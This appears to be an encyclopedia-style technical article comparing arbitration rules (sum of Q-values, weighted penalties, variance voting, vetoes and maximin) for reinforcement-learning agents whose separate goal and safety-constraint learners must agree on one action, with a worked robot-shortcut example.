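# Minimum-preference arbitration between learned goals and learned safety constraints

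## Separate learners for a goal and a constraint

Minimum-preference arbitration is a way for an artificial agent with several learning components to choose actions. One component, the goal learner, estimates how well each action serves the agent's main task. The others, the constraint learners, estimate how much harm each action is likely to cause, for example through a collision. An arbiter, which may be a fixed formula or another learning component, uses these estimates to choose a single action. Under the minimum-preference rule, it chooses the action whose lowest score across all learners is highest. The research literature has no settled name for the rule, so "minimum-preference" is a descriptive label. Other rules add the scores together or exclude actions that score too badly on the constraint. The practical question is which of these rules, if any, makes an agent keep to a constraint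 when breaking it would help with the main task.

### States, rewards and Q-values

The learners in such an agent use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. At each time step, the agent is in some state, such as a robot's position and surroundings, and takes an action. It then receives a number called the reward and enters a new state. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

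Actions can pay off or do damage long after the agent takes them. A learner therefore estimates the sum of future rewards and not just the next one. A discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards the later they arrive: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The resulting estimate for one action in one state is the Q-value. For a learner *i* with its own reward $R_i$, in an agent that follows policy π, *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives the definition as

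$$Q_i^{\pi}(s,a) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

Q^π(*s*, *a*) is the expected total discounted reward when the agent starts in state *s*, takes action *a*, and follows π from then on. The superscript matters because an action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards, so a Q-value is correct only for one particular policy.

Two classic update rules estimate Q-values from experience but make different assumptions about how the agent will act afterward. In both, *r* is the reward just received, *s′* the new state, *a′* an action in that state, and α the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

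| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Update | $Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,]$ | $Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,]$ |
| Next action assumed | the best one by the learner's own values | the one the agent really takes |
| Type | off-policy | on-policy |

Sarsa is named after the data its update uses: state, action, reward, state, action. Suppose a learner's current estimate is 5, the reward is 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. In the new state, the learner rates its best action at 10, but the agent takes another action, which the learner rates at 4. Q-learning uses the best action's value and raises the estimate to 7, while Sarsa uses the value of the action taken and lowers it to 4.3. If the agent has only one learner, this gap comes mostly from exploration, since the agent otherwise takes the learner's best action. With several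 learners, another learner's values may repeatedly determine the next action, so the gap can persist.

### Several learners, one body

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, infer that an agent with many objectives must resolve conflicts among them before it moves, because it has only one body. Designers usually resolve these conflicts in the reward, by combining task success and harm into one number that a single learner maximises. The alternative is to keep the rewards separate, let each learner form its own Q-values, and resolve the conflict among those values when the agent acts. Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, treats this run-time choice between conflicting goals as a problem in its own right.

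*Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) describes an agent made up of separate learners, called modules. After each step, every module receives the action the agent took, the change of state, and its own reward, then updates its own values. No module directly controls the agent's actions, so a constraint learner also learns from steps that the goal learner's values decided, and vice versa.

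*Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) writes the arbiter in its general form as a function *f* that fuses the individual values into an approximation of the value for the whole problem:

$$Q^*(s,a)\approx f\big(Q_1^*(s_1,a),\dots,Q_n^*(s_n,a)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the part of the state that learner *i* needs. The same work lists as a disadvantage that someone has to choose *f*. For a safety constraint, the choice of *f* and the accuracy of its input values matter most.

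In some designs, each learner only recommends an action, and the arbiter picks among the recommendations. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that each learner should instead supply a Q-value for every possible action. Their arbiter then takes the action with the highest sum. In an earlier paper, Humphrys pointed out that the Q-values for actions a learner would not choose are usually ignored, although they show how much the learner loses if the agent does something else, and on which actions it can compromise. A recommendation alone does not include this information. In *DAMN* (Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation), a control architecture for mobile robots, modules either vote for actions or indicate how useful possible states of the world would be, and a central arbiter combines what they send.

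Recommendations do have the advantage of needing no common scale. Simpkins and Isbell used this principle to build an arbiter that learns which module to follow in each state. The agent then executes the action that module ranks highest. They acknowledge the drawback that the best action in a state may be one that no module would have chosen.

### Reasons for keeping the constraint apart

The oldest argument for separate learners is that they reduce the size of the problem. In Simpkins and Isbell's test world, a rabbit on a 5 by 5 grid looks for food and avoids a wolf. The rabbit, food and wolf can each be on any of the 25 squares, so a single learner has 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 states. With two modules, one needs to track only the rabbit and food and the other only the rabbit and wolf, which makes 625 states each. Because the rabbit has four moves, the single learner needs a table of 62,500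 Q-values, while the two modules need 2,500 each. A second wolf with its own module would add another 2,500 Q-values, whereas the single table would grow to more than 1.5 million.

The drawback of this saving is that the food module has no information about the wolf, so it gives the same value to food next to the wolf as to food in an empty corner. Only the arbiter can take both the food and the wolf into account. If the arbiter is itself a learner and needs the full state to do this, much of the saving disappears. With one entry per state and module, its table has 31,250 entries, half as many as the single learner's.

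An experiment by Dulberg and colleagues suggests that separate learners have advantages beyond smaller state spaces. Their agent moves about a grid and has to keep four internal stores near a set level by visiting places rich in the matching resource. One version used a single neural network trained on a combined reward. The other used four networks, one per store, and added up their values. Both versions had about 1.09 million trainable parameters. The modular agent did as well as the best single networks or better, with hardly any random exploration. Narrower inputs cannot explain the difference, because all four networks received the full input. Halfway through a run of 30,000 steps, the researchers fixed one store at a level the networks had never encountered. The modular agent kept the other three stable, while the single network showed no clear recovery. These results are encouraging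 for learning with separate networks, though they come from a toy world. The four stores also counted equally, so the experiment does not test whether one can be protected when it conflicts with the others.

Another motive for separating the learners is reuse. A programmer who has a working collision-avoidance learner would like to put it into the next robot unchanged. Simpkins and Isbell imagine one programmer writing the food module and another writing the wolf module. They point out that if the wolf module's values are on a much larger scale, an arbiter that adds values will follow that module almost exclusively. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also aims to reuse subtask solutions in new, more complex tasks. Reuse can also make a constraint learner less accurate. By the definition of the Q-value, an on-policy constraint learner estimates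 harm under the behaviour of the agent in which it learned. Pairing it with a new goal learner changes that behaviour, so the old estimates may no longer be right.

Finally, separate values let people see how much gain and how much harm the agent expects from an action. A single Q-value of 3 could mean a gain of 3 with no harm, or a gain of 12 and a harm of 9. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes a robot that learns one map of Q-values for each component of its reward and acts on their sum. People can look at the separate maps to see why the robot preferred one action to another. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* proves that for a reward made of weighted components, the weighted component Q-values add up exactly to the Q-value of the whole, as long as all components refer to the same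 policy.

### What it takes for a constraint to bind

A constraint binds when the behaviour the agent executes satisfies it, however much the goal learner would gain by a breach. The literature defines "satisfies" in several ways. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven formulations, three of which matter most for arbitration. All seven share a framework, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a safety specification, typically a cost signal *c* and a limit ξ, to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The agent looks for the highest-reward policy that respects the limit.

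A constraint can allow no violations, so the cost must stay within the limit $\xi$ at every step $h$ with probability 1: $P_\pi[c(s_h,a_h)\le\xi]=1$. Researchers have aimed for this in fields such as planetary exploration and medical treatment.

**A bounded probability of ever violating.** The chance of entering an unsafe state at least once during a run must not exceed ξ. With ξ = 0.01, a robot may collide in one run out of a hundred, regardless of how many times it collides within that run.

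A **bounded expected cost** constraint requires the average accumulated, discounted cost to be at most ξ: $E_\pi\big[\sum_h \gamma_c^h\,c(s_h,a_h)\big]\le\xi$, where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. Authors who mention a CMDP constraint without qualification usually mean this one. It is popular largely because the expected cost has the same mathematical form as the value of the reward, so established methods also apply to it.

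The differences are considerable in practice. Suppose each collision costs 1, there is no discounting, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1. A thousand runs may then contain a hundred collisions. If these occur in a hundred different runs, the probability of a run having any collision is 10 per cent, but if ten runs have ten collisions each, it is 1 per cent. The per-step standard would allow no collisions. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that its expected-cost constraint does not guarantee that every run stays within the limit. Its safety theorem says that, with high probability, all the policies selected during learning have expected costs within the limit. Readers can easily mistake this for a bound on the probability of an accident.

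An expected-cost constraint can nevertheless bound the probability of a violation if the designer chooses the cost carefully. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, so capping that number also caps the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) for an unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) for a safe one, where T+1 is the number of steps and δ the tolerated probability. If the expected total cost is at or below zero, the policy takes at most δ unsafe steps on average. However, a policy can meet the probability bound and still fail the cost constraint, as the ten runs with ten collisions each would with δ set at 0.05. Discounting also weakens the guarantee, because late violations add little to the total. At a discount factor γ of 0.9, a collision at step 50 has a weight of about 0.005.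 The paper bounds the resulting excess over δ at the order of δT(1−γ) and offers a stricter cost to remove it.

Some limits are budgets that apply to a total over many steps. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use before it reaches a charging station must stay below what the battery holds. An arbiter, however, decides one step at a time. Wachi and colleagues show how to turn a budget into a limit on each step by tracking how much of it remains and requiring that no step use more than that. Without that figure, an arbiter can't tell whether a small use of energy will empty the battery.

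When the standard applies also matters. Many algorithms for expected-cost constraints are designed to reach the required level of safety only after learning converges, whereas those for per-step limits are typically designed to guarantee it during training too. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter standards usually reduce reward.

A constraint learner of the kind described here outputs an expectation, so a near-certain scratch and a remote chance of serious injury can have the same Q-value. In the special case where the learner receives −1 at the first violation, the run ends there, and γ is 1, the Q-value is exactly minus the probability of ever violating the constraint.

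### A robot with three options

A small example is enough to compare the arbitration rules. A robot has to reach a destination and can wait, take a detour, or take a shortcut through a corridor where people walk. It has one goal learner and one constraint learner. The constraint learner's values are zero where it predicts no harm and negative otherwise.

| Action | Goal value | Constraint value | Acceptable to the designer |
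|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −8 | no |
| Detour | 7 | −1 | yes |
| Wait | 2 | 0 | yes |

The goal learner ranks the shortcut first, the constraint learner ranks waiting first, and both rank the detour second. An arbiter that received only each learner's top recommendation could choose the shortcut or waiting, but not the detour.

The last column is the designer's judgement and does not follow from the numbers alone. The detour also carries some expected harm, which the designer accepts. The example assumes that all values are correct, which is not guaranteed for real constraint learners. Here, the constraint binds if the robot stays off the shortcut whether the goal learner values it at 10, 100 or 1,000.

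## Choosing by the sum of values

An arbiter can add up the learners' Q-values for each action and take the action with the highest total. In the robot example, the shortcut scores 10 − 8 = 2, the detour 7 − 1 = 6 and waiting 2 + 0 = 2, so the robot takes the detour. This result depends on the size of the goal values. If they were five times as large, the totals would be 42, 34 and 10, and the robot would take the shortcut.

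Russell and Zimdars named this sum rule Q-decomposition in 2003. Sprague and Ballard published an equivalent method the same year and called it GM-Sarsa, where GM stands for "greatest mass". According to Simpkins and Isbell, researchers have applied GM-Sarsa or methods derived from it to robot control, interactive stories and maintenance scheduling in the petroleum industry.

### How Q-decomposition works

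The agent repeats the following cycle:

1. Each learner sends the arbiter its Q-value for every action in the current state.
2. The arbiter adds the values for each action and executes the action with the highest total, apart from occasional random moves for exploration.
3. Each learner receives its own reward and observes the new state.
4. The arbiter picks the next action in the same way and tells the learners which one it picked.
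5. Each learner updates its estimate with the Sarsa rule, using its own value for that next action.

The values add up because the rewards do. Suppose that the total reward is the sum of the learners' rewards and that all learners use the same discount factor. For any single policy π, the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

$$\sum_i Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)=E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_i R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]=Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

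Sarsa keeps every $Q_i$ tied to the same policy, because all learners use the action that the arbiter really picked. Adding up their updates gives

$$\sum_i\big[Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\,(r_i+\gamma Q_i(s',a')-Q_i(s,a))\big]=Q(s,a)+\alpha\,(r+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a))$$

The right-hand side is the Sarsa update of a single learner that receives the total reward *r*. If *a′* is also the action with the highest total, then $Q(s',a')$ equals $\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, and the right-hand side becomes the Q-learning update for the whole problem. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) studies agents of this type, and its first version contains this proof for learners that all observe the full state.

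Russell and Zimdars likewise state that local Sarsa learners produce the globally optimal policy, meaning the one that is optimal for the summed reward. The agent ends up behaving like a single learner whose reward is task success minus harm. Keeping the constraint learner separate makes its values easier to inspect and reuse, but it gives the constraint no extra protection when the values are summed.

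Learners that observe only part of the state may lose the guarantee. A food learner with no information about the wolf cannot predict when the arbiter will turn away from the food, so it cannot estimate the value of the executed policy exactly. Laroche and colleagues criticise Sprague and Ballard for not addressing this problem. Russell and Zimdars, however, say that much smaller state and action spaces are enough in some cases. They illustrate their results in two domains that require coordinated behaviour, which Laroche and colleagues identify as racing and scheduling.

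Another drawback of ordinary Sarsa is that its values describe the agent's behaviour during training, including random moves. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes a game-playing agent whose values for damage to its own side were often highly negative, even for actions that attacked enemies. The researchers traced this to Sarsa learning while the agent explores. A constraint learner trained this way predicts some accidents that would not happen once exploration stops.

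The remedy is to explore as before but update each learner as if the arbiter's next action were always the one with the highest total value. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues call this decomposed reward Q-learning in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. They prove that the total converges to the optimal value, and each component to its correct value under the optimal policy, when the learners store their values in tables and try every action in every state infinitely often.

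### The illusion of control

Local Q-learning gives a different result. Each learner then updates towards $r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')$, which assumes that from the next step onwards the agent will do whatever is best for that learner alone. Russell and Zimdars called this the illusion of control. When the arbiter adds the values, it gets a sum of separate maxima, and

$$\sum_i\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\;\ge\;\max_{a'}\sum_i Q_i(s',a')$$

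The two sides are equal only if the same action is best for every learner. The more the learners disagree about a state, the more the left-hand side overstates what the agent can achieve there.

Laroche and colleagues give an example of how bad this can get. An agent stands on a grid with one fruit a step to its left, one a step up and one a step to its right. There is a wall below it, and moving into the wall leaves the agent in place without penalty. Each fruit is worth 1 and has its own learner, and γ is 0.9.

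If the agent stays put, each learner's value is 0.9, calculated as if the agent will fetch that learner's fruit on the next step. The total is 3 × 0.9 = 2.70. If the agent moves left, the first learner gets its reward of 1 immediately. The other two fruits are then two steps away, so the move is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to each of their learners, and the total is 2.62. Staying put has the higher total, so the agent chooses it. Its state doesn't change, so it keeps making the same choice and never eats anything.

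Moving has the higher correct value. The agent can reach the first fruit on its first step, the second on its third and the last on its fifth, for a total value of 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 = 2.47. Waiting one step first is worth 0.9 times as much, or 2.22. Local Q-learning overstates both values, adding 0.48 to staying put but only 0.15 to moving.

Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They compare the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey in philosophy that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it cannot choose. The comparison fits only partly, because the agent's options are not tied, so breaking ties at random would not free it. An agent may also wander among several attractor states without reaching any goal.

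In the fruit example, the problem occurs for any discount factor γ between 0.5 and 1. Laroche and colleagues prove that a state cannot be an attractor if every move can be undone, no reward is negative, and γ is at most 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of actions. With four moves, γ can be at most 1/3, which makes the agent very short-sighted. The guarantee also doesn't cover a constraint learner, because its rewards are negative. They also prove that there are no attractors if, for every learner, no action is worse than losing a turn. This condition can hold in scheduling, but a harmful action violates it whenever the constraint learner has a harmless alternative.

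The same optimism can make a dangerous route look safe. Suppose the robot's shortcut takes two steps. Entering the corridor is harmless, but once inside, the robot can either drive on, for a goal reward of 10 and a harm of 8, or turn back and get nothing. With γ = 0.9, a constraint learner trained by Q-learning assigns entering a value of 0, because its own best next action is to turn back. The goal learner assigns entering a value of 9, because its own best next action is to drive on. The total of 9 exceeds the detour's 6, so the robot enters. Inside, driving on scores 10 − 8 = 2 and turning back scores 0, so the robot drives on. If both learners had evaluated the arbiter's actual next action, entering would have scored 9 − 7.2 = 1.8, and the robot would have taken the detour.

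### Tests in mazes and games

Laroche and colleagues compared several ways of training the learners in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze with 76 positions, earns 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 when one of two randomly moving ghosts touches it. The game has about 10²⁸ states, far too many for a table of values. Each possible fruit position had its own learner, and the training methods differed in which future actions the learners assumed.

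| Next action assumed by each learner | Name | Behaviour with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own best action | Egocentric | Goes to the centre and stays there until a ghost comes close |
| Any action, with equal probability | Agnostic | Keeps away even from distant ghosts and rarely eats all the fruit |
| The action the arbiter would take | Empathic | Nearly optimal |

The egocentric version barely beat a simple single learner at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.4 it was nearly optimal and finished games about 20 turns sooner than the others. However, a low discount factor makes distant rewards so small that noise can hide them. When the researchers added noise to the rewards, the empathic version did better than the egocentric one, even with noise of 100 times the variance. The empathic learners had only partial information about the state, so theory did not guarantee convergence, but they always converged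 in these experiments.

Even the stuck egocentric agent avoided the ghosts perfectly. A player can dodge a ghost at the last moment, so a learner that assumes it will be in control on the next step loses little by waiting. In the two-step corridor, however, once the harm is one step away, turning back means giving up the whole task.

The agnostic approach has succeeded on Ms. Pac-Man, one of the hardest games in the standard Atari set. Van Seijen and colleagues beat the game with their hybrid reward architecture, which divided it into hundreds of subtasks. Laroche and colleagues report that its learners estimated values as if future actions would be random. The designers also rescaled the values according to how many fruits were left, because the danger from the ghosts would otherwise have outweighed the value of the last fruits.

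Juozapaitis and colleagues tested a version of the hybrid reward architecture that uses local Q-learning in Cliffworld, a grid with cliffs worth −10, gold bars worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ends the run. The agent reached the square directly below the treasure, then kept moving right into a wall until time ran out. They traced this to the separate value for gold, which was calculated as if the agent would go back for the gold after hitting the wall, whereas taking the treasure would end the run and any chance of gold. Versions trained with Sarsa or decomposed reward Q-learning found the best route, and their component values nearly matched the exact ones. In a simulated moon landing, these two methods also learned to land safely, while the policy learned with local Q-learning kept getting worse.

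These tests support training the learners on the arbiter's choices whenever the arbiter adds their values, but they do not cover whether a safety constraint holds when the task reward grows.

### How large a penalty has to be

Assume now that all values are correct for the executed policy. The sum rule rejects a forbidden action *a* if some allowed action *b* has a higher total. Rearranging the totals gives the condition

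$$Q_{\text{goal}}(a)-Q_{\text{goal}}(b)\;<\;Q_{\text{constraint}}(b)-Q_{\text{constraint}}(a)$$

The left-hand side is what the goal learner gains from the breach, and the right-hand side is the harm that the allowed action avoids. The constraint holds if, in every state the agent reaches, every forbidden action has an allowed alternative that satisfies this inequality.

For the robot, the shortcut gains 3 over the detour and does 7 more harm, so the condition holds. If the goal values are five times as large, the gain is 15 and the extra harm is still 7. The shortcut then also beats waiting, with a gain of 40 for 8 more harm. The constraint fails once the goal values grow by a factor of more than 7/3, or about 2.3. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that adding and scaling rewards does not create a strict order of priority,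 because a low-priority task with large enough rewards can still determine the choice.

The obvious fix is to multiply the constraint values by a weight λ. To rule out a forbidden action, the weight must satisfy

$$\lambda\;>\;\frac{Q_{\text{goal}}(a)-Q_{\text{goal}}(b)}{Q_{\text{constraint}}(b)-Q_{\text{constraint}}(a)}$$

for at least one allowed action *b* that does less harm than *a*. With the larger goal values, λ must exceed 15/7, or about 2.1, to keep the robot off the shortcut.

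A designer who does not know the values in advance can set the weight for the worst case. If the task reward at each step lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$, two goal values can differ by at most $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. If, in every state, some allowed action also has a constraint value at least δ higher than that of any forbidden action, a weight above $R_{\max}/((1-\gamma)\delta)$ is enough to rule out the forbidden actions. The gap δ must hold under the policy that the new weight produces, since changing the weight changes the policy and therefore the Q-values.

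This weight can be very large. Suppose the task reward is at most 1 per step, γ is 0.9, and a forbidden manoeuvre adds one expected collision per thousand uses. If a collision counts as −1, δ is 0.001 and the safe weight is 10,000. With γ = 0.99, the safe weight is 100,000. Such weights also magnify errors in the constraint values. At a weight of 10,000, an error of 0.01 shifts the total by 100, which is ten times the full range of the goal values at γ = 0.9.

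Too large a weight also stops the robot from doing acceptable things. With the original goal values, the detour scores 7 − λ and waiting scores 2, so any weight above 5 makes the robot wait. If the goal values can grow by up to a factor of *K*, the weight must exceed 3*K*/7 to rule out the shortcut when they are largest and stay below 5 to permit the detour when they are smallest. No fixed weight can do both once *K* exceeds about 11.7.

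An infinite penalty does not solve this either, because if every action carries even a tiny chance of harm, every total becomes minus infinity and the arbiter cannot compare the actions. With a finite penalty, the constraint holds only until the goal learner's gain outweighs the penalty, so it is not strictly binding. It may still be good enough if the designer knows a reliable upper limit on that gain.

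### Learners with different scales

Choosing the weight is harder when different people have written the learners. Simpkins and Isbell tested this in their world of a rabbit, food and a wolf. The food learner received 1 for a meal and −0.1 for every step without one. The wolf learner received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step on which the rabbit avoided it. They then multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by 10, as if another programmer had written that learner, and GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score.

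The score gave 1 for a meal, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. A rabbit that always avoided the wolf but never ate would score 0.5 per step, so a lower score after the change could mean either that the wolf caught the rabbit more often or that the rabbit was more cautious. Multiplying the food learner's rewards would be more worrying for safety, but the researchers did not test this.

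Their own arbiter, Arbi-Q, learns which module to follow. It showed no such loss and worked equally well whether the modules used Sarsa or Q-learning. With the original rewards, it scored similarly to GM-Sarsa.

However, Arbi-Q needs its own reward, which the programmer has to write. Simpkins and Isbell suggest thinking of it as the greater good that the modules serve, or as the score in a video game. In their test, the arbiter's reward was the same score used to compare the methods, so Arbi-Q trained directly on the measure of success, while GM-Sarsa had only the modules' rewards. This makes the comparison less even than it looks, but it doesn't affect the main finding that rescaling a module leaves Arbi-Q's performance unchanged.

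The arbiter's reward also brings back the trade-off between goal and constraint. Compared with an uneventful step, a meal adds 0.5 and a meeting with the wolf subtracts 0.5. Ignoring discounting, two extra meals would more than make up for being eaten once. To protect the constraint, the programmer would have to choose a larger penalty, repeating the calculation from the previous section.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

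There is a theoretical reason why every arbiter that solves the scale problem has a drawback. *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming* (Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, 2006) treats the agent's modules as voters choosing a single action and applies Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result on the limits of voting systems. As Simpkins and Isbell summarise the argument, no arbiter can meet all five of the following conditions if the agent has three or more actions.

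| Condition | Requirement | Sum of Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The arbiter can handle any set of modules | Meets it |
| Unanimity | If every module prefers A, the arbiter selects A | Meets it |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Making another action C available does not change how A compares with B | Meets it |
| Scale invariance | Rescaling one module's Q-values does not change the choice | Fails |
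| Non-dictatorship | No module gets its way all the time | Meets it |

The sum rule gives up scale invariance, and so does the worst-loss rule, which compares the sizes of different learners' losses. Simpkins and Isbell say that Arbi-Q gives up non-dictatorship if one regards the arbiter as a special module, and that the other conditions still hold by Arrow's theorem. But the theorem implies only that the five conditions cannot all hold together, so one must check separately whether an arbiter that drops one of them meets the other four.

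Choosing a learner at random is not a good solution. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that if the arbiter does this at every step, even a very unlikely learner will eventually be chosen. If that learner favours a disastrous action, the agent will then take it. A learner with a 0.1 per cent chance per step has a 63 per cent chance of being chosen at least once in 1,000 steps.

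Some of the conditions are less attractive for a safety constraint than they sound. A designer rarely needs an arbiter that can handle every set of modules. Full scale invariance would also discard useful information, because the robot would make the same choice if all the predicted harms were multiplied by 100, even if the larger figures were correct.

### Dividing by the variance

Ecoffet and Lehman tried to remove arbitrary scales while keeping some information about how much is at stake. Their learners represent moral theories, such as utilitarianism and theories based on rules. Each theory has a credence, the probability the designer assigns to its being right. They argue that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the units in which it measures right and wrong.

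They first tried giving each theory an equal budget of votes for a run. In a single decision, each theory put its whole budget on its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence won regardless of the stakes. The system also almost never chose a compromise, even one close to acceptable for both theories, like the detour in the robot example.

Their alternative, variance voting, computes the votes directly from the Q-values. The agent takes the action with the highest total vote *V*:

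$$V(s,a)=\sum_i\frac{C_i}{\sqrt{\varepsilon+\sigma_i^2}}\,\big[Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big]$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence of theory *i*, and $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of its Q-values over all actions in state *s*. The variance $\sigma_i^2$ measures how much its values differ between actions, averaged over the states the agent encounters. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Ecoffet and Lehman train the learners with a form of Sarsa to avoid the illusion of control. In a test based on the trolley problem, multiplying one theory's values by 10 changed the choices made by an ordinary weighted sum but not those made by variance voting.

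Once the variances have settled, variance voting is a weighted sum with weights $C_i/\sqrt{\varepsilon+\sigma_i^2}$. The condition for ruling out a forbidden action therefore still applies, with weights that come from the data. If the robot faces only the choice between shortcut, detour and waiting, and both learners have equal credence, the detour wins with both the original goal values and values 100 times as large.

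The method gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives instead. Ecoffet and Lehman show this by adding a "doomsday" action to the trolley problem. The action harms a large number of people and neither theory would ever choose it, but adding it changed many decisions between the other actions. It increased the variance of one theory's values more than the other's, which reduced that theory's influence on those decisions.

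This is a serious defect for a safety constraint. Suppose the robot could also race through a crowd, an option with a goal value of 0 and a constraint value of −100. The next table gives the totals after normalisation, with a credence weight of 1 for each learner.

| Action | Goal value | Constraint value | Total without the new action | Total with the new action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −8 | −0.29 | 1.78 |
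| Detour | 7 | −1 | 0.76 | 1.19 |
| Wait | 2 | 0 | −0.47 | −0.05 |
| Race through a crowd | 0 | −100 | – | −2.93 |

The new action ranks last, but adding it makes the robot switch from the detour to the shortcut, because the difference between 8 and 1 becomes almost negligible next to a harm of 100. Ecoffet and Lehman note that one could detect and remove the doomsday action in their example because another action is better under both theories. They see no obvious way to extend this to more complex cases.

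Averaging over states also makes the strength of the constraint depend on how often the agent meets danger, which has little to do with how serious the danger is. If 99 out of 100 states involve no danger, the constraint learner's values in those states are all zero and its variance is a hundredth as large. Its votes in the one dangerous state then count ten times as much, and the robot waits instead of taking the detour.

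### Whether a safety veto is a dictatorship

A safety veto deliberately breaches the non-dictatorship condition when it is a strict priority rule, because the designer has decided that the constraint learner should win. Such a rule keeps only the actions that are best for the constraint learner, and the goal learner can only break ties between them. In the robot example, the only action left is waiting.

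A threshold veto with a limit of −2 instead removes the shortcut and lets the goal learner choose between the detour and waiting. The robot takes the detour even though the constraint learner ranks waiting first, so the constraint learner is not a dictator in the sense of the theorem.

The threshold veto fails universality, because in some states every action may fall below the limit, and the agent then needs a separate fallback. It also depends on the scale of the constraint learner. If that learner's values are divided by 5 and the limit stays the same, the shortcut's value becomes −1.6 and the veto no longer removes it. The scale of the goal learner has no effect. The veto still excludes the shortcut when the goal values are multiplied by 5 or by 1,000, which no fixed weight in a sum can ensure.

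## Choosing by the lowest preference

A threshold veto lets one particular learner exclude actions. Under the minimum-preference rule, any learner can do so, because the arbiter judges each action only by the lowest score that any learner gives it. It then takes the action whose lowest score is highest:

$$a^*=\arg\max_{a}\;\min_{i}\;P_i(s,a)$$

$P_i(s,a)$ is learner *i*'s preference score for action *a* in state *s*. The score can be the Q-value itself or a rescaled version of it, and the robot behaves very differently in the two cases.

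In published work, this way of choosing is usually called maximin, rather than "minimum-preference" or "weakest-preference". *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) describes it for agents with several objectives. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged a society by the position of its worst-off member.

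With the robot's raw Q-values, the lowest scores are −8 for the shortcut, −1 for the detour and 0 for waiting, so the robot waits and never reaches the destination. It would also wait if the destination were worth 1,000. The constraint learner's values are never positive and the goal learner's values are all positive, so the constraint value is always lower and the goal values have no influence. If several actions are harmless, they all have a lowest score of 0, and the arbiter cannot single out the one that leads to the destination. A designer can fix this last fault by breaking ties with the next-lowest score.

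### Putting the scores on a common scale

The obvious remedy is to convert each learner's values to a scale from 0 to 1. If $L_i$ and $U_i$ are the lower and upper ends of a range that the designer fixes in advance for learner *i*, the score is

$$P_i(s,a)=\frac{Q_i(s,a)-L_i}{U_i-L_i}$$

For the robot, a range of 2 to 10 for the goal learner and −8 to 0 for the constraint learner gives these scores:

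| Action | Goal score | Constraint score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The robot now takes the detour. If the goal values grow fivefold and the ranges stay the same, the lowest scores become 0, 0.875 and 1, so the robot goes back to waiting but still avoids the shortcut. An action's lowest score can't be higher than its constraint score. The rule therefore rejects a forbidden action whenever some allowed action's scores are all higher than the forbidden action's constraint score. Unlike the condition for the sum rule, this one doesn't depend on how much the goal learner gains from the breach.

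Choosing by the lowest preference depends on the allowed actions being good enough for the task. Suppose the constraint range runs from −16 to 0, because worse accidents than the one in the corridor are possible. The shortcut then has a constraint score of 0.5. The detour still wins, but if it is closed, the robot takes the shortcut, with a lowest score of 0.5, over waiting, with a lowest score of 0. Making no progress on the task scores 0, the same as the worst possible accident.

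The choice of range can also lead the robot to take the shortcut despite the constraint, even when the detour is open. With a constraint range from −*R* to 0, the shortcut's constraint score is 1 − 8/*R*, which exceeds the detour's 0.625 once *R* is larger than about 21. If a careful designer extends the range to −100 to cover driving through a crowd, the shortcut's lowest score rises to 0.92 and the robot takes the shortcut down the corridor. The width of the range affects how much the constraint counts, as the weight λ does in the sum rule, and it is just as easy to get wrong.

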